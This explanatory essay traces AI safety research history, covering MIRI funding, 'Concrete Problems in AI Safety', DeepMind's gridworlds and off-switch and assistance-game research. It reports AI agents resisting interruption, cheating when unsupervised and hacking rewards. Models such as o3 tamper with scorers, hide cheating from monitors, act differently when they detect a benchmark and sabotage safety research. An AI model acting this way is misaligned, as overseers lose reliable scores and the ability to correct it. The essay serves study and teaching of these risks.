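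In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years and said it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more grants in the field, so it worried less about what a large grant to MIRI would signal. Its advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it was more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

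Outsiders could not check the new review, because Open Philanthropy lacked permission to publish the reviewer's name or reasoning. But neither stated reason was about how much MIRI could spend. MIRI had asked for this kind of money a year earlier. Since then, one expert's opinion had helped raise the yearly grant to two and a half times its previous size, which shows how much of the earlier caution came from the difficulty of judging the work.

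### Does a 10% chance argue for less money or more?

Earlier in 2017, Dewey had set out his own reasoning about highly reliable agent design, the core of agent foundations. He doubted that MIRI's theory would describe the first advanced AI systems. He also expected that more AI researchers would have become strong advocates of the work if it were very promising. Several had taken up other ideas that MIRI had promoted, such as corrigibility, which is a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. He therefore found it hard to blame researchers' lack of interest in highly reliable agent design on MIRI's style or its distance from universities.

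These two doubts left Dewey about 20% confident that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming that relatively little other alignment research took place. His preferred alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. If this worked, it would leave little for agent foundations to add. He was roughly 75% confident that such research was more promising than MIRI's, which lowered his estimate to about 10%. He did not go much lower because he respected MIRI's researchers, who had thought about these risks for a long time and were far more optimistic than he was. He thought it would be a mistake to give their view only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his.

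Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from drawing AI researchers into the field, and he thought agent foundations was worse at this than other safety research. But he also thought other funders and researchers were especially likely to neglect it, so his support would make more difference. MIRI could also expand if it had more money. He said this was not generally true of technical safety work, where grants also took a lot of his staff's time. He concluded that MIRI should have enough money to keep gathering evidence about whether its theory would apply to advanced AI, and to give other researchers a chance to come across the theory. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and was ambivalent about paying for more.

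That last step is questionable. The one-in-ten chance that MIRI's theory would significantly help to prevent a global catastrophe applies only if the research reaches maturity, and a donor can only improve the odds of that happening in time. An extra $1.5 million a year therefore buys less than a one-in-ten chance of such help. Suppose that MIRI had a 5% chance of completing its theory in time on $2 million a year, and a 7% chance on $4 million. Doubling the budget for ten years would cost $20 million. It would raise the chance of a mature theory by two percentage points, and the chance of one that helps by a tenth of that, or one in 500. The money would then be well spent if such help were worth more than $10 billion. These odds are invented, and realistic ones could be much worse. But people who thought AI might permanently damage or end civilisation would have valued such help at far more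 than $10 billion, so the case for a larger budget holds even if the odds are many times worse.

A low chance of success can still be a reason to decline a grant if the money would do more elsewhere. That reason was weak for Open Philanthropy because, by Karnofsky's account, its senior staff's time was scarcer than its money, so an extra $1 million a year for MIRI did not have to come out of another safety grant. Dewey's other reasons for restraint were better. If a bigger MIRI had put off even a few good machine learning researchers, the field might have lost more than it gained. But his 10% estimate, taken alone, is a reason to give MIRI more money.

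Cotton-Barratt reached a similar view in late 2016 for a different reason. He thought that safety work close to mainstream machine learning was short of people, and that more money would do little for it. MIRI had a stream of potential recruits and had just missed a fundraising target. He guessed that this consideration favoured MIRI by a factor of five to twenty for someone allocating money rather than labour.

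### What MIRI did when the money came

MIRI's spending in 2017 did not support the idea that it was mainly short of money. In April it planned to spend $2.1 million to $2.5 million that year, but it spent only about $1.9 million, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*. More research staff than usual had left, so the team grew less than planned. MIRI had also spent slightly less than it budgeted in 2016. An extra million dollars in those years might have helped it recruit or keep people, but it was not spending all the money it had already set aside for salaries.

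Meanwhile, MIRI's income jumped. It raised just over $5.1 million in 2018 and described this as a 12% drop, so it must have raised about $5.8 million in 2017, three times what it spent that year. Cryptocurrency, then near a peak in price, made up 42% of the 2017 contributions. An anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in the cryptocurrency Ether, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, was a major supporter of MIRI's winter fundraiser.

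By December 2017 MIRI had also raised its estimate of how much money it could use. It planned to hire about ten new research staff over two years, and said the amount it could use would rise roughly in line with the number of researchers it could add. With ten times the funding, it said, it would pay candidates competitively for trial periods and recruit more widely. Once more money could no longer speed up hiring, it would probably start separate projects to attack the problem from other angles.

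MIRI could now plan for this because it was changing what it worked on. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described new research directions that Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had begun. They hoped to find a new basis for AI that was easier to understand and align than the neural networks of the day, and to test ideas by writing software. MIRI could use excellent engineers from many backgrounds for this work. Before, Soares wrote, it had only known how to speed up its research with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". His remark is probably the best evidence that agent foundations itself could not have absorbed a much larger budget before 2018. MIRI could have paid more mathematicians of this kind, but more donations would not have quickly produced them.

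In 2018 MIRI spent $3.75 million, almost $1 million more than it had projected. About $300,000 of the excess went on securing and renovating a new office, and about $170,000 on nine research interns who stayed for two and a half months on average. MIRI spent much of the rest on workshops for computer scientists and programmers. It also raised the pay of some staff who earned well below market rates. It added three researchers in 2018, and in May 2019 it expected to reach six to eight of its planned ten by the end of that year.

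Most of the unexpected money therefore paid for recruitment and premises, and only indirectly for research. Some of this field-building worked. The eight workshops MIRI ran that year led to one full-time hire, four interns and around ten people with good prospects of joining within a year. A summer programme that MIRI ran with another non-profit received more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 applications for 20 places in 2017. Evan Hubinger, one of MIRI's interns, co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper about trained systems that develop goals of their own. Such programmes would have attracted fewer applicants in 2015, but funding them then might have produced trained people by 2018.

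It is much harder to say what the research money bought, because in November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private by default. Soares argued that a better theory of aligned AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could easily predict which ideas would do so. He added that researchers had reported thinking more freely in private, and that explaining half-formed ideas took time. He admitted that the policy would make it harder to attract researchers and get outside criticism, and harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support. One person who assessed safety groups for donors found this very awkward, since an institute with important secrets would look the same from outside as one with nothing to show.

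MIRI published some grades for its public work on agent foundations. During 2018, Scott Garrabrant, who led that work, predicted the year's progress in five categories. Progress fell short of his prediction in three and matched it in two, and he rated it no higher than "weak-to-modest" in any category. MIRI warned that the grades were a poor measure of its overall progress, because it had kept more of its work private than Garrabrant had expected.

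The grants kept growing anyway. Good Ventures lists a 2019 grant of $2,652,500 over two years, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another of $7,703,750. According to MIRI (2020), the new grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant together provided $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budget. This was three and a half times the yearly amount of the 2017 grant. Yet Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee had set the figure by combining its members' judgments. If much the same view of MIRI could justify both amounts, that view cannot have been enough to determine how much MIRI should get in 2016 either.

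MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about four times as much as in 2017, though some of this went to moving staff during the pandemic. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem was slow progress, since he thought the field had to finish before other people built very powerful AI.

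MIRI had enough money when it gave up its earlier plan. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) described its funding situation as good, and it held no winter fundraiser. It received its two largest gifts from individuals the next spring. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the anonymous investor of 2017 gave $15.6 million and Buterin gave $4.4 million. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million a year of the investor's gift until 2025. Together, the two gifts nearly equalled the usual estimate of what the whole field spent from 2014 to 2017, and MIRI received them while it was still looking for a new plan. It later turned towards policy and public communication. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), a reader welcomed the change but wondered whether staff recruited largely for technical knowledge could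 make the switch.

MIRI's later growth shows that it could spend several times its 2016 budget, but gives little reason to think the extra money bought much alignment research. However, the research that failed was a newer project, not the agent foundations work that Open Philanthropy had declined to expand. MIRI continued that work alongside the new research and was still publishing new frameworks in 2020, including one for reasoners whose list of possible worlds may leave out the real one. One failure also doesn't show that the money was a bad bet, since a donor who shared Dewey's estimate would have expected the research to fail most of the time. Hiring four to six more researchers in 2016 would have been reasonable at $1.5 million a year, if MIRI could have found them. With a budget of $10 million, MIRI would have run short of suitable mathematicians almost at once.

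## Did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" open up work that could be done at once?

In June 2016, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out problems that anyone trained in machine learning could start on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called these problems "ready for experimentation today". MIRI's theoretical work, by contrast, needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. A grant from FLI's 2015 competition helped support Christiano.

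"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covered accidents, meaning unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It left superintelligence aside on the grounds that discussions of it could become needlessly speculative and imprecise. But it predicted that the same problems would matter more as AI systems became more capable and took on more important jobs.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

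Amodei and his co-authors illustrated all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

Negative side effects are damage that a system does because its reward doesn't account for it. A cleaning robot may knock over a vase if that lets it clean faster. Its designers could penalise broken vases, but they couldn't list every breakable thing in an office, so Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the environment. If the penalty compares the room with its original state, the robot will resist every change, including those that people make. It is better to compare the room with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, although suddenly doing nothing can itself be harmful, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They suggested an experiment in which an agent is rewarded for moving a block across a simulated room, with vases in new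 places each time, to see whether it learns to avoid the vases without being told to.

The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 point for every step. The short path takes two steps and breaks a vase, and the long path takes six steps and breaks nothing. The robot also loses some number of points, called the penalty weight, for each unit of change it causes. Moving the box counts as 1 unit, and breaking the vase adds 2 more.

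| Penalty weight | Short path | Long path | Standing still | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (too low) | 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 | 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 3 (right) | 10 − 2 − 9 = −1 | 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 | 0 | Goes round the vase |
| 5 (too high) | 10 − 2 − 15 = −7 | 10 − 6 − 5 = −1 | 0 | Refuses to work |

Any weight between 2 and 4 works here, though the designers of a real robot would not know the range in advance. No weight works if a broken vase counts as no bigger a change than a moved box, because any penalty large enough to save the vase also stops the robot from delivering the box. The hard part is therefore measuring change, because tuning the weight cannot make up for a bad measure.

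Reward hacking is obtaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can turn off its vision. If it is rewarded for using bleach, on the assumption that more cleaning uses more bleach, it can pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and his co-authors argued that such cases have common causes, such as imperfect sensors and rough measures of success, so researchers should study them together instead of blaming each designer. They suggested trip wires, which are loopholes that designers leave open deliberately and monitor to detect when a system exploits them. They also proposed experiments in simulated worlds where an agent can distort its own perceptions, for example by altering the light that reaches it. A good agent would still pursue the real goal.

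Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system on tasks that people cannot quickly or easily judge. A person could spend hours inspecting an office that a robot had cleaned, but not after every practice run. The robot would have to learn mostly from signs that are quick to check, such as visible dirt, and only occasionally from a full inspection. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed several tests, the simplest of which was to take an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and show the agent its reward in only 10% of attempts. Researchers could then see whether it learned nearly as fast as usual, and move on to Atari games.

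Safe exploration concerns the risks a system takes while learning. A cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can write a few safety rules by hand, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but they can't write one for every way a power grid might fail. Amodei and his co-authors wanted a set of simulated worlds with many kinds of hazard, and one agent design that could learn to avoid them all.

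Distributional shift occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained in. A cleaning robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, and one that has never seen a pet might try to wash a pet with soap. Machine learning systems often stay confident in such conditions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed the challenge of training a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings so that it accurately estimates how likely its transcriptions of noisy or accented speech are to be correct.

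Researchers could start immediately because the games, the pole-balancing task, the speech recordings and standard agents for comparison were already in common use. Each experiment could also fail in a way everyone would recognise. A speech recogniser that can flag its likely errors is useful today, so a doctoral student could work on one without holding any view about superintelligence.

But the five problems were not equally ready to be worked on. Amodei and his co-authors described their ideas about side effects and reward hacking as preliminary, and thought fully solving reward hacking would be very difficult. They proposed good experiments, but mostly didn't know which methods would succeed in them.

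### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI found the best-known example of reward hacking from this period while testing something else. One of its internal benchmarks used CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats but score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes how its agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

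Researchers had understood part of the cause since the 1990s. Designers often add small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. This is safe if the agent gains points for moving to a better position and loses the same number for moving back, because going in a loop then adds no points overall. The targets in CoastRunners kept giving points, which made circling the best strategy, as DeepMind (2020) later explained. Deducting points for moving back helps only when designers know which positions are better.

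OpenAI suggested several remedies, including having the agent learn from human players or from people's judgments of its attempts. The agent could also train on many games and infer a "common sense" reward for finishing the race, since that is the goal of most racing games. OpenAI warned that an inferred reward could have its own errors for an agent to exploit.

### Nine small worlds

In November 2017, eight DeepMind researchers released the first broad set of tests for such problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The tests are nine simulated worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In most of them, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step.

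In the first five worlds in the table below, the agent sees its reward but not a second score that measures what its designers really want. For instance, the designers deduct 5 points from the second score if the agent leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner. In the other four, the two scores are the same, and the difficulty is in earning a high one. Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world.

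| World | What the agent might do wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Press a button that prevents people from interrupting it | A2C pressed it; Rainbow did not |
| Box | Push a box to where it can't push it back | Both ignored whether the move was reversible |
| Absent supervisor | Take a forbidden short cut when nobody is watching | Both took it |
| Boat race | Move back and forth over one target instead of finishing a lap | Both did so |
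| Tomatoes | Put a bucket over its head, so that every plant looks watered | Both did so |
| Whisky | Drink whisky, which makes most of its later moves random | Rainbow drank it; the test did not suit A2C |
| Lava | Fall into a lava lake that has shifted by one cell since training | Both failed, with average scores of −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C |
| Friend or foe | Choose badly between two boxes when a friend, an enemy or chance has placed the prize | A2C did almost as well as possible; Rainbow did poorly against the enemy |
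| Island | Step into water while learning the way to the goal | Both learned the way, but stepped into the water more than 100 times |

The off-switch and whisky tests produced the most interesting results. Rainbow estimates how good a situation would be if it acted as well as possible from then on. An interruption therefore doesn't lower its estimate for the route where it happened, so Rainbow doesn't learn to prevent interruptions, as Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had predicted in 2016. But the same method leads Rainbow to drink the whisky, because its estimates leave out the stumbling that follows. A version of Rainbow that learned from what it actually did, including the stumbling, avoided the whisky. Researchers could now show on an ordinary computer that the same property can make an agent safe in one situation and unsafe in another.

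Otherwise, the two agents mostly failed the suite's tests. Leike and his co-authors expected this, because neither agent had any way to handle a reward that omits part of what its designers want. They acknowledged that grading an agent on a hidden score can seem unfair. They wanted methods that would work in many environments without access to that score, such as a general preference for reversible actions or a habit of asking people.

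Researchers had made some progress on such methods by the end of 2017. Tom Everitt and colleagues, for instance, had studied agents whose sensors can mislead them. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns how good a situation is only by being in it, so it can't tell when a sensor fails there. They showed that an agent that also has evidence about situations it is not in, such as a person's advice, can sometimes detect and ignore a faulty sensor. By then researchers had clear tests and a few partial solutions, mostly in theory or on toy problems.

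### Objections to the list

Leike and his co-authors agreed that a method that works on a ten-by-ten grid may not work on a capable AI system. They offered their gridworlds as a minimal check, since an agent that behaves dangerously in them is unlikely to be safe in harder environments, though passing would prove little. This is a fair defence of the gridworlds as tests, but a donor paying for a solution would have needed harder tests very soon.

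Critics could also say that parts of the list were already ordinary research topics. "Concrete Problems" conceded this, calling safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five, and distributional shift also had a large literature. But the paper noted that researchers had not yet tried the older methods for safe exploration with deep neural networks, and "AI Safety Gridworlds" still found little such work in late 2017. That makes these topics tractable, but it weakens the case for philanthropy, since anyone building a robot already has a reason to pay for them. "AI Safety Gridworlds" argued for giving faulty rewards priority because an agent usually earns more reward by becoming more robust, whereas a faulty reward gives it no reason to correct the fault.

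A third complaint is that none of the five problems is about systems that deceive their overseers. "Concrete Problems" did warn, in one sentence, that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire, avoid it, and do harm in less obvious ways, but it proposed no experiment. "AI Safety Gridworlds" went further with the absent supervisor, a test environment developed with Max Harms and others at MIRI, and compared it to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. Even there, the agent could see whether the supervisor was present and did not have to work it out. The complaint is therefore mostly right about the 2016 paper, though researchers had begun to address the omission within a year and a half.

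### What became of each problem

The five problems became a common way of dividing up AI safety. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applied them to systems that evolve through selection instead of being trained by reward. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used them, including the robot example, eight years after the original paper. Their continued use shows that the list was clear and useful for teaching, but not that anyone had solved the problems.

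Safe exploration became an established research field. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its benchmarks, which include the gridworlds and Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. Research on side effects was less conclusive. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) cites a method from Berkeley that treats the stated reward as incomplete and avoids side effects "to some degree". It also repeats the difficulty raised in *Concrete Problems*, that complex environments contain too many possible side effects to penalise one by one.

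In the examples of distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a system becomes incompetent in a new environment without detecting it. Later researchers identified a second form, in which the system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. They trained a game-playing agent to fetch a coin and found that it had learned to reach the end of the level, where the coin usually was. Research on scalable oversight led to learning from human feedback, which developers adopted widely, and to harder questions about tasks that people cannot judge.

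### Reward hacking ten years later

Reward hacking, seen earlier in a boat-racing game, also occurs in the most capable AI systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such systems, tested OpenAI's model o3 on a range of programming and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task that required o3 to write a fast program. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring software had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing so that the program appeared to run almost instantly. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because o3 could read the scoring code there. On one task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

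Ignorance does not explain o3's behaviour, though it could explain that of the boat, which had no concept of races. METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan for its fast program was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. METR also tried adding instructions to another task, with 20 runs for each version. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the rise from 16 to 19 could easily be chance, but the instructions plainly did not solve the problem. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who tried its tasks, though they earned more for higher scores and had other ways to cheat.

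Newer models have also cheated often. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

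Reward hacking can cause harm beyond a wrong score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI overview (Rogero 2026), describes how OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests. It also cites work by the AI developer Anthropic in which models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

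Some developers have since reduced the behaviour, but how much depends on the test. The security company Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The same model cheated 11% of the time on the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, and about 30% of the time on a third benchmark. Gray Swan's figures for other developers' models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

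A low rate can also mislead. The third benchmark comes from a small research group that includes peralice, who discusses the results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). In one test, a deliberate trap much like the trip wires proposed in 2016, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden short cut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they cover only one setting, but they are close to what Amodei and his co-authors feared about trip wires and what Leike and his co-authors tested with their absent supervisor.

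Developers have several ways to reduce reward hacking, but none fully prevents it. They can make tests harder to exploit, but capable models find new loopholes. They can train a model to avoid whatever a monitor catches, but under strong pressure models have learned to hide their cheating from the monitor. METR thought it more robust to use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them. Anthropic has had some success with telling models during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that they don't learn to disobey instructions when they do it. Rogero concludes that nobody has a solution that will keep working as models become more capable.

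This does not mean that the problem was badly posed in 2016, since a problem can be clear and open to useful experiments yet go a decade without a full solution. Researchers can usually agree on whether a program solved a task or tampered with the scorer, although METR found some ambiguous cases, such as a model that searched for leaked answers that did not exist.

### What could more money have bought in 2016?

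More money could have brought the first experiments forward. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asked for simple simulated worlds in June 2016, and DeepMind released a suite of them 17 months later. Its agents were tiny neural networks, so the work mainly took people's time. At the end of 2016, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimated the safety effort at OpenAI and Google Brain at only 0.5 to 1.5 full-time researchers. At its estimate of $300,000 per researcher, five more would have cost $1.5 million a year, less than MIRI's budget. *Changes in funding* also called for more senior researchers who could lead work on "Concrete Problems", because few people were yet ready to run such a team.

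It is much less likely that more money would have solved reward hacking. AI companies with far larger budgets have since had commercial reasons to stop their products from cheating, and they have not done so reliably. Researchers in 2016 also had no system that understood an instruction and cheated anyway. They could study agents like the boat, which needed a better description of the goal. Developers can now give a model a very good description and use a second model to judge its work, but they still have to worry that the first will learn to fool the second.

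Extra researchers might still have made a difference by the time such models arrived, because they could have had years of practice in building tests that are hard to exploit, and perhaps a better theory of which training methods encourage cheating. Nobody knows how much cheating this would have prevented. But side effects and reward hacking had received little study by 2016, and the first experiments were cheap, so a donor who could find someone to run them did not need to wait for a better agenda.

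## What did assistance games solve, and what did they leave open?

A faulty reward does limited harm if people can switch the system off and fix it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which MIRI first released in October 2014, explains why a very capable system might not let them. It examines several ways of designing a corrigible system, one that lets people correct it, and finds that none works. In 2016, Russell's group at Berkeley proposed another approach, the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows.

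### The shutdown problem

Suppose a machine expects to earn 10 more points if it keeps working and none if someone switches it off. Keeping people from the switch then raises its expected score, provided that doing so loses it few points. The machine needs no survival instinct for this. Even if it can work out that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it still acts on the goal it has.

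Soares and colleagues set five conditions for a solution. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no reason to prevent the press, and no reason to cause it. Any machine or program it builds should shut down at the press too. Until the press, the original machine should pursue its normal goal.

The programmers could deduct points for deceiving people or blocking the button, but the machine would still have a reason to look for tricks that the penalties don't cover. They could instead award points for shutting down on command. If the award is 4 points, the machine still does better by keeping people away from the button. If it is 20, the machine does better by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only an award equal to the score the machine expects from staying on, in this case 10, removes both incentives, and the programmers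 would have to change the award whenever that expected score changed.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a method called utility indifference. Whenever someone presses the button, the machine receives the reward it would have expected if nobody had. This removes any reason for the machine to give up anything to change the odds of a press. But Soares and colleagues found two faults in their version of the method. One is that a machine that writes software for heavy building equipment would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make that equipment obey the button, because the adjusted reward makes up for whatever the machine would lose by leaving the equipment running.

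The other fault is that the machine can gain by pressing its own button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the award for a press, which matches that score, would also rise to 10. The machine therefore builds the arm, because it then gets 10 points however the coin lands.

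No proposal met all five conditions, but the research problem was unusually clear, since anyone could suggest a scoring rule and check it against the list. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) listed three broad approaches. One was indifference. Another was to build agents that act as if shutdown will never happen, like the game-playing agent Rainbow in DeepMind's off-switch test. The third, from Berkeley, was to make the machine uncertain about its own goal.

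### A goal that only the person knows

Computer scientists already had methods, known as inverse reinforcement learning, for inferring what people want from what they do. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues identified two flaws in using these methods for alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself, when its goal should be for the person to have coffee. Second, the methods assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching, when she could teach the robot more by showing it where the spare beans are and letting it practise.

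In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world. Each round, both see the state of the world, choose an action, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity, θ, that describes what the person wants. She knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and has to learn more from what she does. Because they share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either aim. Alan Fern and colleagues published an earlier, similar model in 2014, but it treated the person as part of the environment, so it could not represent her reasons for teaching.

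*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proved two main results. The first is that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see everything, which is far easier than the general problem of two players who each hold private information. The robot doesn't need to remember the whole history of the game, because its current beliefs about θ are enough for it to play well.

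The second result is that behaving like an expert can be a bad way to teach. Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She can make two items, and then a robot can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02, the most she can get on her own turn. But a robot that takes her for an expert then learns only that she prefers staples, and makes 90 of them, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she earns only 1.00 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

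Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a test in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to find the valuable places by itself. Across 500 random reward settings, demonstrations chosen to teach worked better than demonstrations chosen to score well. The high-scoring demonstrations went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching ones visited the other good spots too. This was decent evidence for the theory, but it involved no real people. The best strategies also assume that the person and robot can agree on a plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called clearly infeasible in reality.

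### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then applied the idea to shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know whether a person would like the result. The robot can act immediately and disable its off switch, switch itself off, or defer to the person by telling her its plan and letting her decide whether to switch it off.

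Suppose a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a person who can switch it off. The action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone. It loses nothing it values when she switches it off, because she does so only when the action would have hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

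Real people make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1, and the robot does better to ignore her. The robot's own confidence matters just as much:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring if she never errs | Highest error rate at which deferring is still worthwhile |
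|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

In this example, the robot should defer exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. As the robot becomes more certain, the human must make fewer mistakes for it to defer. If it is completely certain, it defers only to a human who never makes mistakes.

*The Off-Switch Game* also considers a more realistic kind of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake, but the lesson is the same. Sometimes a robot should not let a person switch it off, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to nursery and the toddler tries to stop it. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. In the model, the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra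 doubt reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from.

This was progress on one part of the shutdown problem. Utility indifference could at best make a machine indifferent to the switch, whereas an assistance game can give it a reason to leave the switch alone. Other researchers could build on the result quickly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in a series associated with MIRI, worked out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

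### Treating a written reward as evidence

People who train AI systems usually write down a reward instead of teaching by example. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat this reward as evidence of what its designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice trains a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training environment has no lava, so her reward doesn't mention it. A robot that follows this reward literally will drive through lava when it later encounters some.

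Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. The robot considers many possible true goals and estimates how well Alice's written reward would have served each one during training. Lava never appeared in training, so a goal that treats it as harmless fits the evidence as well as one that treats it as a disaster. The robot is therefore uncertain what lava is worth, and a cautious planner goes around it.

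In simulated grids, this method did substantially better than following the reward literally. It also helped with a simple form of reward hacking, in which two sensors whose readings had always matched in training began to differ, and the written reward used only one of them. The robot went to a target that both sensors detected. In the harder tests, it avoided lava even though Alice had built no lava detector.

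*Inverse Reward Design* thus offered a partial answer to two problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" within a year and a half of that paper's publication. But the method needed a lot of computation even in small worlds, because the robot had to estimate what would have happened under every other reward Alice might have written. A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't mention might also do very little in a place full of unfamiliar things.

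### What if the machine's doubts are the wrong ones?

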